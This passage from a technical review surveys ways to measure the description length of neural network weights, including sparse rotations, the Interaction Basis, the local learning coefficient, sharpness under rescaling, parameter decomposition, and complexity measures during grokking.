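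They also trained small image classifiers with a hidden layer built from butterfly matrices. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, these classifiers reached 49.9% accuracy with about 39 times fewer parameters, compared with 46.0% for an ordinary layer. As with the cosine codes, the network had a short description from the start, so nobody had to find a basis for existing weights.

### Rotating towards sparsity

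If no agreed transform works, one can search for a rotation that makes the given weights sparse. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, note that minimising the number of nonzero entries is NP-hard, so they maximise the sum of fourth powers instead. A rotation doesn't change the sum of squares, but it increases the sum of fourth powers if it concentrates the same sum of squares in fewer entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) scores 81 + 256 = 337, and rotating it onto an axis gives (5, 0), which scores 625. For a vector of length 1, this score is the inverse participation ratio, which Gromov used to measure how periodic weights were.

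Statisticians have used such scores since the 1950s in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. *Temporal Functional Factor Analysis of Brain Connectivity* (2025) describes the two most popular versions. Quartimax, from 1954, maximises fourth powers, which simplifies the rows of a matrix. Varimax, from 1958, subtracts a second term from this score and simplifies the columns instead.

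Let Y be the matrix whose columns should become sparse, and A the current rotation. The method of Zhai and colleagues repeats four steps.

1. Compute AY.
2. Cube every entry, which makes the large ones stand out.
3. Multiply the result on the right by Yᵀ.
4. Find the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of this product, and use UVᵀ as the new A. This is the rotation or reflection closest to the product.

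In the simplest case, Y is itself a rotation of the plane, and AY is off from the ideal position by an angle θ. Each round replaces tan θ with tan³ θ. Starting from 30 degrees, the error falls to 10.9 degrees, then 0.41, then 0.00002. At exactly 45 degrees, the tangent is 1, so the method stays there even though the score is as low as it can be, but any small disturbance is enough to move it away.

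Zhai and colleagues prove global convergence only in two dimensions. In higher dimensions, they conjecture that when Y is a rotation, every local maximum is a global maximum. All 100 of their random starts reached the global maximum in both 50 and 100 dimensions. They got similar results when Y was a large set of random sparse vectors in a hidden basis. *BOOOM* (2026) compared a general-purpose optimiser with a standard varimax routine on eight problems, the largest of which had 200 rows and 30 columns. Both methods found rotations of similar quality.

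These tests are easier than real weights may be, because a single basis made everything sparse. Suppose instead that a matrix has 20 columns of four entries each. Twelve columns are the four coordinate vectors, three times each. The other eight are

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½),

twice each. A coordinate vector scores 1 and each of the others scores 4 × (½)⁴ = ¼, so the total is 12 + 2 = 14. If we rotate the second group onto the axes, the first group spreads out, and the total is 8 + 3 = 11. Any small rotation away from either position lowers the score. A search that starts near the second position therefore stays there, even though the first is better.

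Starting from several random rotations makes this less likely. The sender should then compare the results by total description length, because the sum of fourth powers is only a proxy for the number of bits.

Having too few columns is also a problem. The guarantee that the best-scoring rotation is close to the true basis requires on the order of n² ln n columns. At n = 64 this is about 17,000, ignoring a constant factor, but a square matrix has only 64. A rotation can give a square matrix many zeros even if the matrix has no structure, as QR decomposition shows. Searching for one rotation that suits many matrices provides more columns and spreads the bits needed to describe the basis across those matrices.

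### The Interaction Basis

A sparse basis for the weights may be a poor choice if it ignores how the network uses them. A large weight has little effect if its input is nearly always zero. *RoShift* (2026) therefore scores a direction q by multiplying the variance of the inputs along q by the squared length of the output from a unit input along q. Eigenvectors give the best directions for either factor alone, but the product has no fixed set of eigenvectors.

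In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) allow stretching as well as rotation to find a basis, the Interaction Basis, in which two such matrices are both diagonal. For each layer, G is the average over the data of the products of pairs of activations. M is the average of the products of pairs of gradients, which measure how much the network's output responds to a small change in each activation.

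1. Rotate the activations to the eigenvectors of G, drop directions in which the activations are always zero, and rescale the rest so that G becomes the identity matrix.
2. Compute M in the new coordinates and rotate to its eigenvectors. This doesn't disturb G, because a rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged.
3. Drop directions that have no effect on the output, and rescale the others.

For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, f₁ and f₂, with average squares of 4 and 1, and the rest of the network uses only their sum. Principal component analysis keeps both axes, since both activations vary. Step 1 halves the first activation, so the sum becomes 2u₁ + u₂ in the new coordinates and its gradient is (2, 1). M has eigenvalues 5 and 0, and only the direction proportional to f₁ + f₂ remains after step 3.

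Applying an invertible matrix to the activations and its inverse to the next weights leaves the Interaction Basis unchanged, apart from reflections of the axes. The basis is therefore a canonical form under this change, except when M has repeated eigenvalues. In a network without nonlinearities, a version that uses only the next layer's gradients reduces to a singular value decomposition and makes the connections between layers diagonal.

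The derivation assumes that one can average activations and gradients separately, and that different layers are roughly independent. Bushnaq and colleagues call these strong assumptions. The basis also has no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't give every feature its own direction if the network represents more features than that.

In a follow-up, *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested the version based on the next layer's gradients. They counted how many interactions between directions in neighbouring layers a network needs to keep its performance. This measures sparsity, but it isn't a description length, because it doesn't include the bits needed to specify the basis.

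On five small CIFAR-10 classifiers, the new basis needed fewer interactions than principal components in every layer. It also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction per layer, whereas principal components spread it over several. In a test of this interpretation, setting the direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

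The method helped much less with language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis performed only slightly better. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others were hard to interpret, as were the principal components. They concluded that the method in its current form doesn't suit large language models.

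### Can a search find the Fourier basis unaided?

They also trained five transformers to add modulo 113. They searched for a basis using the networks' activations and gradients, with no information about waves. They applied a Fourier transform only afterwards, to see what each direction represented. Among the top ten directions in each of three layers, they counted those for which a single Fourier term explained more than 90% of the variance.

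| Training run | Local Interaction Basis | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 |

A search can find many of the waves without information about the task. But usually only about half the directions were clean, and ordinary principal components did just as well in four of the five runs. The newer method was better at leaving out directions that the network doesn't use. In the middle layer, about 14 principal components across the five runs looked irrelevant, compared with 3 directions in the new basis.

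Principal components can mix frequencies because they depend only on the size of the variation. If two frequencies are equally strong, any mixture of their waves is an equally good component. A rotation chosen to make the weights sparse might separate them. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the outgoing weights of most hidden units follow a single frequency. Each of these units needs only two of the ten sine and cosine directions, so such a rotation should keep the frequencies apart. It couldn't determine the phases, because the units use many different ones. This is a prediction from the structure of the weights and would need an experiment to confirm it.

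Even a perfect search of this kind returns each wave as a list of 113 numbers. To reach the 38-bit code, the codec must also identify the list as a cosine, for example by comparing each direction with a library of agreed formulas. The library can be large, since picking one of a million entries takes only 20 bits. Thinking of the right formula in advance is harder. A library of waves would not have helped with the networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects.

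Butterfly matrices could in principle provide the formula, but Dao and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that they would, because their optimiser was given the whole Fourier matrix as its target and a basis search has only the weights. Their construction also needs a size that is a power of two, so a network with 113 labels would need padding.

### Random weights as a control

A search over enough bases will find one in which noise looks structured. Counting every bit, including those that specify the basis, guards against mistaking this for compression. Kraft's inequality implies that at most 2^(65,536−s) codewords can have 65,536 − s bits or fewer. Whatever the search method, a random string of 65,536 bits therefore has at most a 2^(−s) chance of getting a code that saves at least s bits. The chance of saving 30 bits in total by luck is less than one in a billion.

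Counts of zeros, interactions or large coefficients don't have this protection. Anyone using them should run the same search, with the same effort, on weights with no learned structure. Dao and colleagues did this for butterfly matrices by including a random matrix among their targets. The table gives the root-mean-square error per entry. The last column gives the size of a typical entry, which is also the error from setting every entry to zero.

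| Size | Fourier matrix | Random matrix | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000031 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.000010 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 1,024 | 0.000057 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

At size 8, a butterfly matrix has half as many adjustable numbers as the target has entries, so it can fit even noise fairly well. At size 1,024, it has only 0.4% as many adjustable numbers as the target has entries, and it fits the random matrix no better than a matrix of zeros does. A close fit at size 1,024 is therefore strong evidence of structure, while a moderate fit at size 8 is little evidence of it.

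The best control depends on the claim. Shuffling all the entries of a trained matrix keeps their histogram, so it tests whether their arrangement matters. Shuffling only the labels of a modular-addition network keeps the rank and singular values of the embedding matrix but destroys its periodic structure. If a Fourier code still worked after that, it would be relying on low rank, not periodicity.

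For language models, the natural comparison is a network of the same design with freshly initialised weights. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary, which here has more directions than the layer has dimensions. They trained one autoencoder on the inputs of a feed-forward layer and another on its outputs, each with 32 directions active at a time. An added penalty favoured dictionaries in which each output direction responds to only a few input directions.

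Connections were much sparser in trained Pythia models than in the same models with re-initialised weights, both with and without the penalty. The penalty increased sparsity more in the trained models. Heap and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that ordinary sparse autoencoders got about the same automated interpretability scores on random transformers as on trained ones, so sparse connections are better evidence of learned structure than those scores are.

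But they don't give a short code. The main experiments used Pythia-410M, whose activation vectors have 1,024 coordinates, and each dictionary had 65,536 directions. To run the layer in the new coordinates, the receiver would need the input dictionary and the part of the second autoencoder that converts outputs into dictionary entries. Together these have about 134 million weights, 16 times as many as the layer itself.

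## Can a measure avoid depending on the chosen weights?

A canonical form gives equivalent networks the same length, but that length still depends on the rule that picks the form. Another approach is to measure something that is the same at every equivalent weight setting. Researchers met this problem when studying flat minima. A minimum is a weight setting with lower loss than its neighbours, and it is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima are simple in the minimum description length sense, because a sender can round the weights coarsely.

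### How rescaling sharpens a minimum

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling a ReLU network can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. To see why, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, computes b ReLU(ax) and is trained on a single example with input 1 and correct output 1. For positive a, the loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1.

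The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss curves. At any of these minima, its rows are (2b², 2) and (2, 2a²). Its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve ab = 1 and 2(a² + b²) across it. The second eigenvalue is 4 at a = b = 1 but about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the network computes the same function at both points.

In general, multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². If the Hessian isn't zero, the choice of α can therefore make its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. If flatness is defined by the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum, rescaling can bring the first layer so close to zero that this neighbourhood includes a network with a constant output. Flatness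 can also be defined by the volume of the connected region of low loss. In the example, the region where ab is within s of 1 has width 2s/a in the b direction, so its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2s ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this definition.

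The effect of rescaling weights on description length depends on the codec. Suppose the product of two weights, a and b, must stay within δ of 1. At a = b = 1, each weight tolerates a rounding error of about δ. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, a tolerates 10δ but b only 0.1δ. A codec with one step size for both weights then needs 3.3 more bits for each. A codec with a separate step size for each weight, over a fixed range of values, needs 3.3 fewer bits for a and 3.3 more for b. When the same rescaling is applied to two whole layers, these changes cancel exactly only if the layers have the same number of weights.

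Dinh and colleagues also consider changes of variables other than rescaling, which can make sharp minima flat or flat minima sharp. They conclude that flatness means little unless we specify how the weights parametrise the function.

### Sharpness measures that allow for rescaling

One approach is to take the lowest sharpness among all rescaled versions of a network. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) does this with the trace of the Hessian. In the example, the trace is 2(a² + b²), with a minimum of 4 on the curve ab = 1. The paper reports that this measure correlates with the gap between training and test performance about as well as earlier invariant measures.

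Adaptive sharpness instead perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. If rescaling multiplies one weight by 10 and divides the next by 10, a 1% change to the first weight has the same effect on the output as before, so rescaling doesn't change the measure. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that its own measure stays the same when one rescales a single unit or a whole layer.

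Making a measure invariant to one symmetry can make it lose invariance to another. Rotating a transformer's residual stream preserves distances between weight settings, so it doesn't change the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, but it can change adaptive sharpness, which measures each weight's change relative to its size. Suppose two weights are (1, 0) and the loss rises by the square of the distance they move. If the vector of relative changes has length at most ρ, the zero weight can't move and the loss can rise by at most ρ². After a 45-degree rotation the weights are about (0.71, 0.71), and the same limit lets the loss rise by at most ρ²/2.

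*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit. Its measure, an entropy of the Hessian, is invariant to rescaling but not to nonlinear changes of variables. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that rescaling is only one way to get equivalent weights and treats invariance to it as desirable but not essential.

Invariance alone doesn't make a measure informative. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested sharpness measures, including adaptive sharpness, mostly on transformers. Sharpness didn't correlate well with generalisation, but it did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, the sharper minima had lower error on data from a different distribution.

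### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, avoid the problem of infinite volume by staying inside a ball around the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. Specifying this region within the ball takes −log₂(V(ε)/V_ball) bits. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

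The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and m is the multiplicity. If m is 1, halving a small tolerance takes λ more bits.

For a single weight w with loss w², the weights with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε. Their volume is 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For d weights whose squares add up to the loss, λ is d/2.

The loss (ab)² is zero on both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross. Take the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, and consider the quarter where both are positive. If a is below √ε, b can be anything up to 1. If a is larger, b can go up to √ε/a. The area of this quarter is √ε + √ε ln(1/√ε), and the whole cross has area

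V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

So λ is again 1/2, but m is 2. The table compares the bits needed when ε is one millionth and every weight lies between −1 and 1. Lau and colleagues use the last loss as an example of a very degenerate minimum.

| Loss | λ | m | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 20.3 |
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 10.0 |
| (ab)² | 1/2 | 2 | 7.0 |
| a²b⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 4.0 |

For the loss (ab − 1)², the low-loss region near a minimum (a, b) is a strip of width 2√ε/√(a² + b²). The strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), so specifying it within a ball of the same size takes 2.8 more bits. This difference is the same for every small ε, and λ is 1/2 at both points.

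Lau and colleagues prove that λ and m stay the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which affects only c. They stress that V(ε) itself is not invariant at any fixed ε. λ can change if the inverse is not smooth. For example, the substitution w = u³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse is not smooth at zero, and it turns the loss w² into u⁶, which reduces λ from 1/2 to 1/6.

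A direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing to λ, whereas an ordinary weight adds 1/2. The LLC therefore does not count the redundancy that bits-back coding recovers from continuous symmetries, or weights that matter only for inputs outside the data, such as those attached to the blank corner pixels in MNIST.

The LLC also doesn't depend on any pattern in the weights' values. Suppose 113 weights each have a target value, and the loss is the sum of their squared distances from the targets. Then λ is 56.5 whatever the targets are. If the targets follow a cosine, the Fourier code describes them in 38 bits, while random targets would need a separate number for each weight. The LLC measures how precisely the weights have to be set, and moving the minimum doesn't change that.

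For the same reason it can rank functions differently from Kolmogorov complexity. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight,

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function f₁ has an LLC of 1/2, and the lookup table has only 1/16, because w can move a long way from zero before the output changes much. They consider the example contrived and think that λ could depend less on the architecture in real networks, but they leave this as an open question.

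### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Calculating V(ε) directly is impossible for a large network, so Lau and colleagues sample weights near the minimum w\* and measure how much higher their loss is. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*),

where n is the number of training examples and β is 1/ln n. The probability of sampling w is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

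The term with γ keeps the samples close to w\*. In practice the sampler takes noisy gradient steps on small batches of data. Lau and colleagues compared the resulting estimates with theoretical values for networks without nonlinearities, and the estimates were accurate for up to 100 million weights.

The theorem about invariance doesn't carry over to this estimator, because the term with γ uses ordinary distance between weights. Suppose the loss in some direction is hu²/2, where u is the distance from the minimum. The correct contribution to the LLC is 1/2, but a sampler that runs long enough gives

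½ × nβh/(nβh + γ).

In the two-weight example, h is 4 at one minimum and about 200 at the other. Lau and colleagues tested linear networks with γ = 1 and at least 100,000 examples, so nβ was at least 8,700. With those settings, the estimate would be 0.50 at both minima. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30 for their language models. With those settings, the estimate would be about 0.14 at the first minimum and 0.48 at the second, even though the two networks are equivalent.

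*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) varied the scaling factor in a ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant up to statistical error. So the estimator can be invariant to rescaling in practice, but this has to be checked for the sampler settings in use. Lau and colleagues warn that sampler steps that are too small lead to underestimates and steps that are too large lead to overestimates. The estimate can be negative if the sampler finds weights with lower loss than w\*.

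### Does the LLC predict compressibility?

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to description length through a two-part code. The sender doesn't encode weights. Instead, sender and receiver agree on a finite list of probability distributions, spaced so that every distribution the network can produce is within ε of one on the list. The codeword for a distribution takes

log₂(volume of all weight settings / volume of settings within ε of this distribution)

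bits. Equivalent weight settings share a codeword, and distributions that take up more of the weight space have shorter ones.

The best spacing is proportional to 1/n for n data points. A finer list makes the codewords longer but hardly shortens the encoded data, because n data points determine the distribution only to within about 1/n. With this spacing, the whole message is longer than an ideal code for the data by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded amount. With a million data points, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits. The theorem assumes independent data points and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly. It doesn't provide a usable codec, since the sender would have to know the volumes.

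For ordinary quantisation, Urdshals and colleagues argue less formally that each of d weights needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. They compare the volume of one cell of the rounding grid with V(ε), the volume of the low-loss region. But a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside that region. Suppose there are two weights and the loss is w₁², so w₂ has no effect on it. At a tolerance of one millionth, the formula gives 5 bits per weight, but w₁ needs about 10 bits and w₂ needs none. A codec that can divide its bits unevenly therefore needs about 10 bits in total, as the formula predicts, while one with equal precision everywhere needs 20. If the direction with no effect on the loss ran diagonally between the axes, the first codec would also have to rotate the weights before rounding them.

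Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia checkpoints from between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They rounded the weights to an evenly spaced grid, chose its range to minimise the loss, and found the smallest number of intervals that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. This number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over selected ranges of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98.

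This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests. As a model trains, its estimated LLC and the number of intervals it needs generally both rise, and plotting the number of intervals against training steps gives similar curves. The formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of intervals, but the fits use the number itself. A loss increase of 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by 1.65, is far larger than the tiny tolerances that define λ, although other thresholds gave similar curves.

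The other compression methods gave mixed results.

- **Factorisation.** Urdshals and colleagues dropped the smallest singular values of matrices in selected layers. The share of parameters they had to keep mostly rose with the LLC, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model.
- **Noise.** When they added noise in proportion to each weight, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of it. Noise of the same size for every weight gave a more complicated pattern, probably because the weights change size during training.
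- **Cruder rounding.** Setting the grid's range by the largest weight made the linear fits worse.
- **Pruning.** When they removed attention heads at random and retrained, the results were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

The noise and rounding results are what we would expect if compressibility still depends on the scale of the weights. Urdshals and colleagues also absorbed the normalisation layers' scale factors into the next matrices before compressing the models. Rounding a different but equivalent set of weights could have given different numbers.

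The estimated LLCs are only in the hundreds. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 with 100 billion data points would mean about 18,000 bits, or 2.3 kilobytes, for a model with up to billions of weights. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values as an unsolved problem and rely only on comparisons between checkpoints of the same model with the same sampler settings. The strong pull towards w\* may partly explain the low values. At their settings, the formula above gives less than half the correct contribution for any direction with h below 10.

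### Splitting the weights into components

The LLC reduces a network to one number. Parameter decomposition keeps more detail without assuming that individual units or layers are the natural parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into C components that add up to the original. For each input, it minimises a description length, which is the sum, over the components that the input needs, of

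log₂ C + α × (total rank of the component).

Identifying a component takes log₂ C bits, and α is the number of bits used to record how strongly each of its rank-one parts affects the output. The total rank is the sum of the ranks of the component's matrices in all layers. A simple component therefore has low rank, but it can involve many hidden units.

The choice of α determines how finely the method splits the network. Suppose C is 1,024 and α is 16. Two separate rank-one components take 26 bits each, or 52 when an input needs both. A single merged component takes 42 bits whether an input needs one part or both. Merging therefore shortens the average description if more than about 62% of the inputs that need either part need both. With a very large α, all components would have rank one, and with α = 0, they would merge back into the whole network.

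Components that an input doesn't need must be removable in any combination, fully or partly. Otherwise, one could take unrelated expert networks, each good at one task, and add a last component equal to the original weights minus the experts' weights. The components would sum to the original weights, and each input would need only one, but they wouldn't explain how the original network works.

Most of the symmetries in this report leave this idealised length unchanged. Reordering units, rescaling them, rotating the residual stream and changing an attention head's basis are linear operations on the weights. If we apply such an operation to every component, the new components add up to the new weights, and any partial sum computes the same function as before. The ranks don't change either, since the operation only multiplies matrices by invertible ones. This argument doesn't cover equivalences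 that hold only at particular weights, such as those between duplicate units, because removing components changes the weights.

The training objective is less invariant. Rank isn't differentiable, so the method minimises the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power p below 1. Rotations leave this sum unchanged, but rescaling doesn't. If a component has a singular value of 1 in each of two layers and p is 1/2, the sum is 2. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the other by 10 raises it to 3.5. The squared error between the original weights and the sum of the components also depends on scale. An optimiser could therefore split two equivalent networks into different components.

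The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, with small errors. Its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), learns low-rank pieces and tests them by perturbing the weights. The paper describes this test as roughly measuring how degenerate the weights are on different parts of the data, so the method is related to the LLC.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and searches for the removals that do the most damage, instead of relying only on random ones. It also finds that a rank-one matrix can still contain more than one mechanism. Two mechanisms that read the same direction, uvᵀ and wvᵀ, add up to (u + w)vᵀ, which still has rank one. In one toy construction, eight rank-one matrices could contain 64 separate circuits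 in this way.

To discourage such mergers, the method adds a penalty on how often each subcomponent is needed. Up to a constant factor, a subcomponent fully needed at N positions in the text contributes N log₂(1 + N). Splitting one needed at 1,000 positions into two needed at 500 each reduces the penalty from 9,967 to 8,969. The penalty per position is higher for common subcomponents, whereas a code for listing the active subcomponents would give common ones shorter codewords, so the penalty isn't the length of such a list.

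The trained decomposition uses 9,972 subcomponents, and an average position needs 205 of them. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,440 bits. Running the model with only the needed subcomponents raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The decomposition also becomes less accurate as the search for harmful removals runs longer. After 20 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its outputs and the original model's is 0.83, and after 160 steps it is 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because a search could combine many individually harmless pieces of noise into a large error.

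None of these lengths includes the subcomponents. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors with 1,536 or 3,840 numbers in total, so storing all 9,972 takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million for the matrices they replace. The network that predicts which subcomponents each position needs has about 400 million weights in its transformer layers alone.

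## What does a short or long code say about the algorithm inside?

Code length alone does not show whether a network has learned a general rule or memorised its training data. The code can be long even when the network follows a simple rule, because the codec may have no way to exploit that rule. A codec can also compress weights that follow no rule anyone could understand.

### Clean algorithms with long codes

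Gromov's formula for modular addition gives weights with a very short code in the Fourier basis, but a codec that exploits low rank may not shorten them at all. For modulus p = 97 and 128 hidden units, the first weight matrix has 194 columns, one for each possible value of each of the two input numbers. Its 24,832 entries take 397,312 bits at 16 bits each. Each row consists of two waves of the same frequency, one for each input number. A Fourier code needs 6 bits to pick one of 48 frequencies and 16 bits for each of the two phases, which comes to 38 bits per row and 4,864 bits for all 128 rows.

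Each frequency can contribute four independent directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the two numbers. If no more than four units share a frequency and their phases differ, the rows are in general all independent. The matrix then has the highest possible rank, 128, and storing it as two factors saves no space.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained networks of this size and found almost the same thing. They counted how many of the largest singular directions of the first weight matrix they had to keep for the network's outputs to stay within 10% of the original, and how many for it to retain 99% of its test accuracy. Their networks reached 95% test accuracy around step 12,600.

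| Network | Directions needed to keep the outputs | Directions needed to keep the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 116.4 | – |
| step 11,000, before generalising | 122.4 | 119.3 |
| step 20,000, after generalising | 122.3 | 64.9 |
| step 100,000 | 127.3 | 89.1 |
| trained on random labels | 123.0 | – |

Preserving the network's outputs took as many directions after it learned to add as before, and about as many as in a network that had memorised random labels. A codec based on rank would therefore have missed the change, but a Fourier codec could exploit it because the hidden units had become periodic.

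The count based on accuracy nearly halved, mostly because the test became easier to pass. Training raised the median margin between the correct answer's score and the next best from 0.025 to 0.470, so larger errors in the outputs no longer changed any predictions. The training loss also mattered, since networks of the same design trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, needed only 70 or 81 directions to preserve their outputs, depending on the learning rate.

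### Short codes without a clean algorithm

Some of the shortest codes belong to networks that do nothing useful. A random-number generator can produce all of a network's weights from a 32-bit seed, so a receiver who has the generator needs only the seed. Low-rank weight matrices and repeated layers also shorten the code, even when the weights are random.

Unused capacity also shortens codes. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that one can rewrite a wide layer so that the number of units with outgoing weights stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the width. The main step uses linear algebra to show that if the vectors describing the units have rank n, n of the units can replace all the others. This step doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so a wide network may compress well only because it was wider than necessary.

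Proxies for length can also mislead by ignoring the precision of the weights. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store a body of text as a bit string in a single weight. The number of nonzero weights would then be 1, but that weight would need as many bits of precision as the text contains.

Even the Fourier pattern is not reliable evidence that a network generalises. Mehendale and Chopra tracked how periodic the hidden units were, and periodicity rose both in the networks that generalised and in every network that never did. A Fourier code could therefore shorten some weights in networks that can't add pairs of numbers they haven't seen.

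According to *Mathematical Informatics* (2026), an algorithm should give a description of a program that is both succinct and intelligible, but code length can measure only how succinct the description is.

### What the decoder already contains

The expression (a+b)%113 computes addition modulo 113 in nine characters, or 72 bits. If a decoder includes this expression and only has to reproduce a network's answers, one bit is enough to describe any perfectly accurate network, even one that stores all 12,769 sums separately. A code that only has to reproduce the answers therefore describes the function but not how the network computes it. To learn about the algorithm inside, the receiver has to recover the network's own weights, or weights close enough to keep the intermediate activations roughly the same.

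Decoders that contain most of a solution also occur in ordinary research. Urdshals and colleagues cite a result on RoBERTa, a language model with about 335 million weights, in which adjusting 200 numbers reached 90% of the performance of full retraining on a new task. At 16 bits each, these numbers take 3,200 bits to send, but the receiver must already have the original model, so the figure is a poor measure of how complicated a solution to the task is.

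*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, the retraining code that gave Blier and Ollivier their shortest length for MNIST. The sender transmits only labels, because the receiver already has the inputs, the initial weights and the optimiser, and can repeat the training to get the trained weights.

Yang and colleagues define the regret as the total length minus the length of the same labels under the final network. They prove that if the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the weights. This description length is measured with a code based on the probabilities with which the training algorithm produces the weights. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and generalisation error was above 0.9.

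Regret should separate memorising from generalising in modular addition too. Each new random label takes about 6.8 bits to encode, however well the network has memorised the earlier ones, while true sums take almost none once the network has generalised. The sender never encodes weights, so it uses no bits to choose among equivalent weight settings. But we can't tell from regret which algorithm the network has learned, because the decoder finds the algorithm by training.

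The usual defence is to fix the decoder, including its basis, before looking at the networks, and to count the bits needed to describe anything added later. Fixing the decoder in advance works perfectly for a network trained on random labels if the labels are drawn afterwards, because the decoder can't contain them. It works less well for modular addition, since codec designers already know that these networks learn waves. Including the description of the basis in the code length deals with this. The cosine formula takes 168 bits as text, far fewer than the 392,448 bits that the Fourier code saves on Gromov's first weight matrix.

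The code length still depends on the language. If the language had no built-in cosine, the sender would also have to transmit a routine for computing one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of a reference machine one of the outstanding problems in algorithmic information theory, and argues that it amounts to choosing an encoding scheme.

No reply removes this objection completely, but it matters less when the saving is large. A routine that computes cosines from additions and multiplications takes perhaps a thousand bits. That would cancel most of the saving on a single weight vector, but it is negligible next to a saving of 392,448 bits. To reverse that result, a critic would need a language so ill-suited to cosines that the routine takes hundreds of thousands of bits.

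### Measuring complexity during grokking

In grokking, the same network first memorises and later generalises, so the two stages can be compared directly. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) measure the network's complexity by its linear mapping number, which estimates how many different linear functions the network uses and doesn't require encoding any weights.

1. Take the activations of two inputs at some layer and move in a straight line from one to the other.
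2. Measure how closely each output follows a straight line along the way, using the r² of a linear fit, and average over the outputs.
3. Put the averages for all pairs of inputs into a matrix, and scale the sizes of its eigenvalues so that they sum to 1.
4. Treat these as probabilities, compute their entropy in bits, and raise 2 to that power.

The result is c if the inputs fall into c equal groups, with perfectly straight lines within each group and an r² of zero between groups. It is always 1 for a network without nonlinearities.

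Liu and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 31, combine rearrangements of four objects, and compute the XOR of five-digit binary numbers. In all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, and its relationship with the test loss was nearly linear. The norm of the weights had a more complicated relationship with the test loss.

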